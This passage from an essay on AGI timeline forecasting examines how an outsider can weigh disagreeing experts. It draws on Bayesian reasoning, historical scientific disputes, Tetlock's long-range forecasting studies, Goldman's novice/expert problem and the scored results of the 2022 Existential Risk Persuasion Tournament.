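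Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check. In Rosenberg and colleagues' project, the sceptics' final median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. If humanity survives, the sceptics' forecast will get a Brier score of almost zero and the concerned group's will get 0.04. Nobody would be left to calculate the scores after an extinction, so any record people can read will favour those who gave low forecasts, whether or not those forecasts were reasonable.

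Survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. With a 5% risk of nuclear war each year, the chance of avoiding one for 25 years would be about 28% (0.95^25). So 25 years without nuclear war are evidence against a risk that high, but they don't rule it out.

### Why persistence is a poor test

If a dispute has lasted for years, decisive evidence probably isn't available yet, because someone would have used it by now. But the length of the dispute tells us much less about whether such evidence can ever be found, because people would keep disagreeing either way.

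Bayes' rule shows how much less. Suppose an outsider starts with a 30% credence that decisive evidence is available now, 60% that it is still to come, and 10% that nobody can ever have it. She thinks the chance of a lasting split is 10% if the evidence is available, 80% if it is still to come, and 95% if it can't be had. All these inputs are illustrative. She multiplies each starting credence by the matching chance of a split, then divides each product by their total, 60.5%:

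| Decisive evidence | Credence before | Chance of a lasting split | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available now | 30% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Still to come | 60% | 80% | 48% | 79% |
| Can never be had | 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 16% |

The experts' disagreement has led her to nearly rule out that the question can already be answered. It has barely changed her odds between the other two possibilities. She used to think it six times as likely that the evidence was still to come as that it could never be had, and now she thinks it about five times as likely.

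Her view of that comparison still depends mostly on her starting probabilities. If she had begun with 20%, 40% and 40%, the same facts would have brought her to about 3%, 44% and 53%, and she would call the question probably unanswerable.

For AGI, the persistence of expert disagreement may be even less informative than the table suggests. If decisive evidence arrives only when AGI does, the disagreement is about as likely to last until then as it would be if no one could ever get that evidence. Changing the 80% to 95% leaves the odds at their starting value of six to one. Another decade of disagreement without AGI would be a reason to doubt the earliest dates, but hardly any reason to think the question can't be answered.

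### Disputes that lasted for decades

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could work out the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars, but could never learn what they are made of. This was sensible, since chemists needed a sample and nobody could fetch one. But the light reaching telescopes already contained the evidence, though nobody yet knew how to interpret it. Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight by 1814. In 1859, two years after Comte's death, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen found that each element has its own pattern of lines, and Kirchhoff recognised sodium in the Sun. Within a few years astronomers were identifying iron and other familiar elements in the stars.

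The dispute over the age of the Earth took longer to settle. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the planet's loss of heat that its crust had solidified between 20 and 400 million years ago, and eventually narrowed this to 20 to 40 million. Many geologists favored a figure nearer 100 million, based on how slowly sediment builds up. In 1895 John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, pointed out that if heat moves through the deep interior more easily than Kelvin had assumed, the Earth could be billions of years old. He was right about that, but his argument didn't settle the dispute.

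Henri Becquerel's discovery of radioactivity in 1896 led to a new way to date rocks. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, and in 1907 Bertram Boltwood used the proportions of the two to estimate that some minerals were around two billion years old. In 1956 Clair Patterson arrived at 4.55 billion years for the Earth by measuring lead in meteorites. Kelvin and most of the geologists who opposed him had been wrong by a factor of more than ten, and an average of their estimates would have been about as wrong.

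The third case, climate sensitivity, is the most like AI forecasting because it involves computer models, several kinds of indirect evidence and a range of possible values. Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range in 2013, after 34 years of research and enormous growth in computing power.

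Then Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, estimated a two in three chance that climate sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C. The range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C when they varied their assumptions. They combined what scientists know about the processes that amplify or dampen warming, the temperature record since industrialisation, and evidence of climates in the distant past. Values below 2°C were hard to reconcile with any of the three, and the amount of cooling in the last ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5°C. They attribute the narrower range to a better understanding of those processes and to agreement between lines of evidence they judged largely independent.

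*Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* notes that the newest generation of climate models gave a wider spread of sensitivities than the one before, even as the IPCC's assessed range narrowed. Researchers can therefore learn more about the answer while their best-known forecasting tools still disagree. Work on the range has continued since 2020. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024) revised the ice-age evidence in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*.

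People remember these stories because the disputes ended, so the stories can be too reassuring. Physicists have been arguing since the 1920s about what quantum mechanics implies about the world. Part of that argument turned out to be testable. In 1935 Albert Einstein and two colleagues argued that the theory was incomplete. In 1964 John Bell proved that if particles carry hidden instructions that fix the result of every measurement, and nothing done to one particle can instantly affect another far away, then some measurements must differ from what quantum mechanics predicts. Experiments since the 1970s have favoured quantum mechanics.

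Several interpretations of quantum mechanics predict the same results in every experiment we can currently perform. Nobody knows whether a physicist will someday find a test that distinguishes them, as Bell did for the idea that particles carry hidden instructions, or whether no such test is possible. The dispute has lasted a century, but its length doesn't show whether such a test exists.

### How accuracy falls with distance

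If AGI is decades away, forecasting its date means forecasting further ahead than almost anyone has been tested on. Old predictions are of limited help. Open Philanthropy found that most were too vague to score, didn't include the forecaster's level of confidence, or had no simple forecasting method to compare with.

Even precise predictions can be hard to score fairly. A study commissioned by Open Philanthropy assessed a 1978 prediction that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was quite close, at 58.5%, but the study marked the prediction wrong because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and the share had reached 55% by 1985.

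The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting probabilities from political experts in the 1980s. The typical gap between the experts' probabilities and what happened was about 15 percentage points for forecasts covering the next year or two, and about 16 for forecasts that mostly looked three to five years ahead. The experts were also roughly a fifth worse, on the longer-range forecasts, at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't. These declines are less dramatic than Tetlock's often-cited remark that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out" suggests.

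Forecasts for 25 years ahead came due only recently. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups had estimated which countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion, and the 1997 group had also estimated which national borders would change. The table gives their average Brier scores. The "base rate" columns show the score from giving every country the same probability, equal to how often such changes actually happened, which nobody could have known beforehand.

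| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

In every forecaster column, scores get worse over longer periods, partly for reasons unrelated to skill. Only 2% of the nuclear questions had come true after five years, compared with 12% after 25, and it is easy to score well on events that almost never happen. Comparing the errors with the base-rate error is fairer. The nuclear specialists' error was about a third of the base-rate error at ten years and half of it at 25, so they still knew a good deal. On borders, the error rose from around 64% of the base-rate error to 88%, so forecasters had lost most of their advantage. The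 specialists were no better than anyone else on these questions.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has equally firm principles for predicting when a border will move. AGI seems to fall somewhere between the two. It needs chips and power stations that outsiders can count, but there is no agreed way to work out how many are enough.

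These results are encouraging, but they rest on very little evidence. All the nuclear successes come from three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, using a scale with no options between 0 and 10%. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history. They chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance, and few people would now describe AI that way.

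They also extended the trend beyond 25 years. On their fitted curve, border forecasts become no better than always saying 50% just after the 50-year mark, while the nuclear specialists still do better than that after a century. But always saying 50% is a very weak standard for rare events. It scores 0.25, whereas predicting that no new country would declare itself a nuclear power would have scored 0.12 at 25 years. The curve is also based on only three horizons, so it can't show whether a forecaster's knowledge would still help after a kind of change that didn't happen between 1988 and 2022.

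A good forecasting record may reveal little about longer horizons. In 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, while other forecasters put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because no such use occurred, but they would have scored worse if there had been a nuclear war by 2022. For 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group has done better so far does not narrow the forecast for 2097.

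People disagree about whether anyone can forecast decades ahead. Tetlock and colleagues think the question has stayed open partly because neither side has said in advance what would change its mind, so sceptics can dismiss every success as luck and optimists can blame every failure on poor conditions. They propose that the two sides bet on the size of the experts' advantage over other forecasters, measured in standard deviations. Sceptics might predict an advantage of zero beyond five years, give or take 0.1, and optimists 0.2, give or take 0.15. The nuclear specialists' actual advantage was 0.4, which would have severely embarrassed the sceptics and mildly surprised the optimists. Missing evidence isn't what keeps the two sides from committing to predictions in advance, and they could do so whenever they liked.

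### Can anyone usefully forecast the date of AGI?

The first argument against trying to forecast AGI is that the target is unclear. AI's abilities are uneven, so a system might write expert code and fail at simple physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Defining AGI as AI that can do every task at expert level makes the question clear, but doesn't make the remaining distance easier to measure.

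The record of earlier attempts is poor too. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions about AI timelines and couldn't distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Most of those forecasters worked informally, so careful modelling may do better, but nobody can yet show that it does. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that the field may resemble a science whose practitioners haven't yet agreed on what counts as evidence. In that case, more data might not settle the argument until someone finds a better way to frame it.

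These are good reasons to distrust anyone who names a year, but weaker reasons to give up on probabilities, because we can often set rough bounds on a quantity we can't determine exactly. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky compared several ways of estimating when AI will be powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". He was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, which had produced many of the estimates. A method based only on how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much effort they had put in gave 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Another, based on the cost of training a model as large as a human brain, gave more than 10% by 2036 and about 80% by 2100. A survey of researchers implied about 20% and 70% by those years.

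The methods available in 2021 gave very different probabilities of powerful AI by 2100, but none put the chance by 2036 near zero or close to 50%. Karnofsky's own estimates were more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Even these loose bounds could be wrong, particularly since one organisation was behind much of the work. But they rule out the view, common at the time, that nobody needed to think about the subject for several decades.

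Bounds can also be useful when some of the inputs are poorly known. For example, some forecasts rely on estimates of how much computation the human brain performs, which differ by orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the computing power used to train leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, needing 1,000 times more computing power than expected would delay AGI by only about five years. If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, the same error would mean a delay of 20 years. So a forecaster who has little idea how much computing power AGI needs can still learn a lot by finding out how long the rapid growth can last, assuming that computing power is the main thing holding AI back, which many sceptics deny.

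Forecasting the growth of computing power is much easier than forecasting when AGI will arrive, because it depends on factories, electricity and money, and a wrong forecast will show within a few years. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as far more dependable signals than specific dates for AGI. Other parts of the problem can also be answered before AGI arrives, including how long a task AI can finish unaided and what share of AI research it does. People can still draw different dates from the same answers, but by 2030 some of the dates they now disagree about will have passed.

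## Can an outsider tell which experts deserve more weight?

By 2030, events will have ruled out some of the dates that forecasters now defend, but an outsider who has to decide this winter must choose whom to trust without that evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert. He compares the novice to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

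Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help an outsider decide which experts deserve more weight: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best guide. They are also the hardest of the five to get for AGI forecasts.

### Judging the arguments

Goldman calls an expert's claim "exoteric" if a novice can check it and "esoteric" if a novice can't. Anyone can look up METR's published estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, but very few outsiders can tell whether a shortage of chips would hold up a million automated researchers. Most of the claims forecasters dispute are esoteric, and so is the question of how strongly those claims support a particular date.

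A novice can still watch how the experts argue. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't follow the answers. He puts much less trust in quick, smooth replies, which may only show practice. Watching AI forecasters argue rarely shows which of them knows more, because the best-known ones have had years to prepare their replies, and both sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration could summarise each other's case well.

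Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everybody. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the book's website, they advise outsiders to compare both sides' arguments, the book's included, and to treat any explanation of why the experts disagree as an afterthought. They think the quality of the arguments "mostly speaks for itself". In their view, many eminent scientists have expressed grave concerns, and others dismiss these without much of a counterargument.

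This is Goldman's test of who answers objections, except that one side of the dispute is judging the result. Sceptics do have counterarguments, such as the claim that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. Whether those arguments are good is an esoteric question, which an outsider lacks the expertise to judge.

The case for deferring to experts is that their training gives them a significant edge. For this reason, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a philosophy article on Goldman's question, calls settling the issue for yourself "extremely unpromising". An outsider who reads both sides and finds one convincing may have learned only which side writes more persuasively for non-experts.

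Deference makes more sense in medicine than in AI forecasting. Doctors can show that their training helps them diagnose illness, while nobody has shown that training in AI helps anyone predict when AGI will arrive. Goldman distinguishes a strong sense of "expert", someone who knows many of the true answers in a field, from a weak sense, someone who knows the evidence and what other researchers make of it. AI researchers are clearly experts in the weak sense, but nobody can yet show that they are experts in the strong sense on when AGI will arrive.

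An outsider probably has to check some claims herself and rely on other people for the rest. She can check whatever needs no training, such as whether two dates refer to the same event, whether a conclusion follows from the numbers given for it, and whether a forecaster has seen the latest results. If she finds a plain mistake, she can give the claim less weight, just as Christensen was entitled to ignore a friend who said that each person's share of the bill was $450. She has to rely on other people for questions about the chips and the automated researchers.

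### Credentials in a subject without a profession

Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement. Established experts award a degree when they are satisfied that someone has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A credential is useful only if the profession has such methods, and AI forecasting was hardly a profession. In 2021 Karnofsky wrote that questions about when transformative AI would arrive "simply have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them". They draw on neuroscience, economics, history and probability, so no job or degree covers them. He thought the work was closer to predicting an election than to academic political science.

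Karnofsky particularly objected to relying on AI researchers alone. He compared it to asking solar panel or oil companies to forecast climate change. Like those companies, AI researchers would have some of the relevant knowledge, but building powerful systems is a different activity from forecasting. He also thought AI researchers hadn't been thinking very hard about the subject.

Even the most distinguished researchers disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on neural networks that led to modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn about the dangers of superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses those dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares think a split like this shows that AI is an immature field, still at the stage of alchemy. If they are right, a credential in AI is weaker evidence of expertise than one in chemistry. In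 any case, winning a prize for that work doesn't prove skill at forecasting.

Since 2021, METR has begun measuring what AI systems can do, the AI Futures Project has begun publishing its models and revising them in public, and LEAP has begun surveying the same panel over three years. Sarma and colleagues point out that returning to the same people may help show which experts update most appropriately when new evidence arrives. Outsiders also check this work. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader credits a blogger called titotal with fully explaining the institute's mistake about vote shares.

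Karnofsky had hoped for this kind of criticism. He agreed with sceptics that the discussion in 2021 was too small, homogeneous and insular. It is bigger now, but people still become AI forecasters by publishing forecasts, without having to pass an exam, and many of them know each other.

### When a second opinion adds nothing

If 30 experts expect AGI by 2035 and ten don't, the majority counts for less if many of the 30 got their view from the same source. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is usually right, each follower is usually right too, but someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more by polling the followers.

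Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show exactly when a second opinion helps. In an invented example, Maria says that AGI will arrive by 2030, and Tom agrees. For someone who knows both of them, the odds that Maria is right are:

odds after hearing both = odds before × (chance Maria says this if it is true ÷ chance she says it if it is false) × (chance Tom agrees with her if it is true ÷ chance he agrees if it is false)

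Suppose a claim starts at odds of one to one. Maria would make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, so her opinion doubles the odds and brings the probability to 67%. Tom has checked her reasoning against his own data. He would agree with her 90% of the time if she were right and 60% of the time if she were wrong, so his agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5, bringing them to three to one, or 75%.

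But suppose Tom would agree with Maria 70% of the time whether she was right or wrong. His agreement then multiplies the odds by one, so the probability stays at 67%. Tom does disagree with Maria 30% of the time, but he is just as likely to do so when she is right as when she is wrong.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the view most experts hold is often a bad idea, but he denies that opinions without this kind of independence are always worthless. He thinks Goldman's formal argument makes an illegitimate assumption and the examples aren't convincing. One reason to side with Coady is that people choose whom to follow. If capable engineers could have adopted any of several views and many chose the same one, that is some evidence for it.

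AI forecasters rely on much of the same information. They read the same benchmark results, and people who agree about little else cite METR's estimates. Colleagues at one company use the same unreleased models. Goldman notes that even experts who have never influenced each other have often learned from the same third person. *Expert Disagreement* (2017), a column about how experts communicate with the public, says that most expert opinion is secondhand, because experts who haven't read the key studies repeat what other experts say about them.

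Experts' social circles also overlap. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters argued about threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion beneath it, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had all done well at the same sort of short-range forecasting. Because of these shared backgrounds, each group held far fewer independent opinions than it had members.

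Agreement between experts counts for more when they reach it at least partly independently. For Goldman, this can happen when the second expert has separate evidence, or has checked the first expert's reasons for flaws and found none. So if an economist who studies hiring and an engineer who tests models forecast the same date, their agreement would be strong evidence, probably stronger than agreement among a dozen engineers from one laboratory. For the same reason, Goldman thinks a small group can outweigh a large one. He wouldn't tell a novice to side with creationists over evolutionary biologists, even if there were more creationists.

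### Who gains from an early date?

Goldman reports a study of research on new cancer drugs. Among studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions about the drug, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have put their money into the most promising drugs. But company-funded studies reach unfavourable conclusions so rarely that the absence of one shouldn't reassure a reader much.

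The heads of AI companies are in a similar position. Early dates help them to raise money and to hire people who want to be there when it happens. Imagine a chief executive who would announce an early date 90% of the time if AGI really were close, and 75% of the time if it weren't. An outsider who starts at 50% and hears him announce an early date should move only to about 55%. If he announced a late one, she should drop to about 29%. (These percentages are invented, but any strong bias has this effect.)

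For sceptical audiences, *Expert Disagreement* recommends finding an expert whose view is not the one you would expect from them. Erdil is a good example because his dates are much later than those of Hassabis, who runs the company Erdil works for. Sceptics who shorten their timelines deserve attention for the same reason.

Changes in a forecast are also informative, because an incentive that stays the same can't explain them. In December 2025, Hassabis stood to gain from predicting early dates just as much as he did in October 2026, yet his forecast moved much closer in that time. This would be fairly good evidence that he had seen something new if he hadn't admitted to choosing urgent language for effect.

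People on the other side have interests too. LeCun left Meta to start a company developing an alternative to language models, and it will find investors more easily if they believe language models are a dead end. A professor whose methods have gone out of fashion, or a critic who has called AI overhyped for ten years, has a reputation to protect. People who warn about catastrophe sell books and depend on donations from those who share their fears. Goldman worries about whole research communities that exaggerate the strength of their evidence to win funding. Novices find this very hard to detect because everyone they might ask belongs to the community.

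When both experts have something to gain, Goldman thinks only a clear difference between their interests helps an outsider decide which deserves more weight. AI laboratories clearly have far more money at stake than their critics. That is a reason to discount what executives say in public, but a much weaker reason to discount an engineer's answer in an anonymous survey.

An organisation's opinions can be lopsided because of who joins it, even if everyone is honest. Suppose 200 of 1,000 engineers think AGI is close, and half of those 200 join an AI company, compared with a tenth of the other 800. The company then employs 100 people who think AGI is close and 80 who don't. Most of its staff expect AGI soon, although nobody has learned anything or been paid to say so. The reverse may happen at universities, where the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were more sceptical of explosive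 growth. Staff at the laboratories do know things that others don't, but an outsider can't tell from a difference in average opinion how much of it comes from that knowledge.

Selection affects forecasting studies as well. In the 2022 tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that spending months arguing about the end of the world is a more unusual choice for a biologist than for a hobbyist forecaster, so the experts who stayed might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including that AI could kill everyone. The commenter proposed testing this by giving participants personality tests.

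### What the 2022 tournament found

Goldman argues that a novice can use an expert's track record, even though she normally can't judge the expert's claims when they are made, because she can check some of them later. In 2001 hardly anyone could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Someone who repeatedly makes claims that only experts can judge at the time, and that everyone can later see were true, evidently has some expertise.

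The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest test of this kind that includes AI. From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, with payments for accuracy and for persuading others. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

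Both groups had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
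| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

So the experts did better on AI, though they also thought most of this was unlikely. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and it wasn't statistically significant. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored at about the third percentile of participants.

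The superforecasters were further off than the experts on AI but closer on some climate questions. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters seem to have done better here because they expected less change, a habit that would have hurt them on AI. An outsider should therefore hesitate to call either group better forecasters in general.

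The typical member of each group did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains this by noting that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change would presumably have failed badly on AI benchmarks, so this result is no reason to prefer that method for forecasting AI.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began a smaller test in 2021. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several sets of forecasts for the benchmarks MATH and MMLU. In the first year, everyone's forecasts were far too low. Paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected a score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and the best model got 50.3%. A year later the best score was 69.6%, slightly below Steinhardt's own median, and the Metaculus forecasts were also fairly accurate.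 He ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, with Hypermind last.

His explanation of why some forecasters did badly may be more useful than the ranking. In the summer of 2022, a model called Minerva raised the best score on the MATH benchmark from 7% to 50%. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters still put the 95th percentile of their forecast for 2024 at 55%, apparently because they had missed the news. The AI experts may have done better only because they had heard it. One participant knew GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did, and declined to forecast on that question.

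Steinhardt used to think that AI experts were even worse than other forecasters at predicting progress. He changed his mind when he compared formal forecasts and noticed that his earlier impression came from hallway conversations. The experts who enter a forecasting contest may be better than those who don't, but he suspects they also try harder when they have to write down a number and can win a little money. An outsider should give a formal forecast more weight than a remark the same person makes in an interview.

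### Forecasts that ran too fast

After years in which AI beat expectations, a person who always predicted rapid progress would seem highly skilled at forecasting. Some forecasters will also have impressive records by luck alone. If 1,000 commentators each tossed a coin to answer eight yes-or-no questions, about four of them would get all eight right, and those four would get the most attention. It therefore helps to look for forecasts that could have proved wrong because progress was slower than predicted, as several did.

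In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected old predictions like this and noticed that forecasters often placed human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the current date. Sarma and colleagues ask whether recent surveys show the same pattern. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 24 years. In the 2024 survey the figure was 18 years, so both fit the pattern. But in the 2016 survey it was 45 years, and the forecast date has been getting earlier, whereas a date that always stayed 20 years away would get later with each survey. The history is a reason to distrust any single date in the 2040s, but it doesn't show that researchers have ignored the evidence since 2016.

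The record of past AI forecasts is also not as bad as its reputation. Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy study that found hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions from that time were.

Laboratory leaders have made predictions with deadlines, which can now be checked. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, said in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, which was wrong. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but this did not happen across the software industry. That October he said it was true inside Anthropic. Because his original prediction was vague about whose code he meant, both sides could claim to be right. He did better in August 2023, when he suggested that within two or three years an AI might seem much like a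 well-educated person in an hour's conversation.

The AI Futures group has overestimated some developments and underestimated others. In early 2026 it graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025, and found that measured progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The group was grading its own work, which is a reason for caution, but the result was unfavorable to its own scenario. That autumn, METR's estimate for Anthropic showed a much larger speed-up than the group had expected.

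The LEAP panel's early results resemble those of the 2022 tournament. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems, would be 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

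That makes the panel look five years too slow, which is probably unfair. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems between them. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so the panel had in effect predicted two correct answers, three too few.

Forecasts for a single year ahead have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the median answers to a survey about 2025. They were about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. They were fairly close on a test of computer use and a test of bug fixing, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Many who explained their Cybench forecasts hadn't extended the existing trend and said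 only that the benchmark looked hard.

Even a professional forecaster's predictions can be out of date within weeks. Ajeya Cotra published a set of predictions for 2026 in mid-January. By early March, she already thought her forecast of how long a software task AI could complete was too low, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. For a while she thought this prediction had proved wrong, but she then decided that the case was more ambiguous. Few forecasters assess their own predictions this openly, and it is easier to judge how much weight to give those who do.

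### From benchmarks to AGI

So far, short-range accuracy hasn't shown whose long-range views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried as the least accurate quarter.

This doesn't prove that short-range skill is irrelevant. The participants were all fairly good forecasters, and when people's scores are close together, it is hard to detect a relationship with anything else. The 38 questions covered hydrogen prices as well as AI, so a comparison using only the AI questions might give a different result. The long-range forecasts were also about risk rather than dates. Still, an outsider can't claim that the tournament's best forecasters support her side.

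Other hints conflict. Participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. But a commenter on the institute's announcement noted that some forecasters with outstanding records in another contest, including the group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that confirmation bias might have played a part.

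Part of the problem is how far ahead the forecasts look. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. But the start of 2035 is almost 3,000 days from the end of 2026. AI systems now do about as well as superforecasters on questions of this kind, and one won the Metaculus Cup in September, but the Cup's questions were also due to resolve within months.

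The tournament's next set of answers arrives in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. So three more years without AGI would do little to show that the superforecasters had been the better judges.

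### How much more weight?

In the table of AI results, the experts gave the four outcomes between about two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. An outsider who multiplied the four ratios and trusted the experts about 65 times as much on AI would repeat the mistake of counting the guru's followers. All four results came from the same few years of rapid progress in language models, so someone who misjudged that progress would probably get all of them wrong together. As a rough estimate, if we treat them as a single observation with a typical ratio, the evidence favours the experts by a little less than three to one.

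Giving some experts three times the weight of others is probably near the upper limit for questions about AI test scores in the next few years. For the date of AGI, the ratio should be closer to one, because nobody has found a link between short-range accuracy and good long-range judgement. In the LEAP survey, the experts' and superforecasters' median dates for AGI are only three years apart, so weighting one group over the other hardly changes the answer.

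The gap that matters is between the LEAP panel and people like Kokotajlo, and no tournament has compared them on a long list of the same questions. The panel underestimated progress on programming problems, while the AI Futures group overestimated progress in 2025 and underestimated Anthropic. Someone impressed by the last few years might give the AI Futures group twice the weight of a typical panel member, and someone impressed by past predictions of AGI that came too early might do the reverse. The evidence doesn't rule out either choice, but it gives little support to a ratio of ten to one and none to ignoring one side.

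Even giving one expert twice the weight of another has a modest effect. Erdil puts the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20% and Kokotajlo puts it at 50%, so the average with equal weights is 35%. Doubling Erdil's weight lowers the average to 30%, and doubling Kokotajlo's instead raises it to 40%.

Only a specific fault that an outsider can find justifies a larger difference in weight. The superforecasters who hadn't heard about Minerva started from the wrong point, and anyone who noticed this in 2022 could have heavily discounted their MATH forecasts without knowing any mathematics. The same check works now. Someone who forecast the pace of AI research before METR's November report, and hasn't said since whether it changed their mind, deserves much less weight on that question than someone who has read the report and explained why they changed their forecast or kept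 it.

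## How can a split panel be turned into one forecast?

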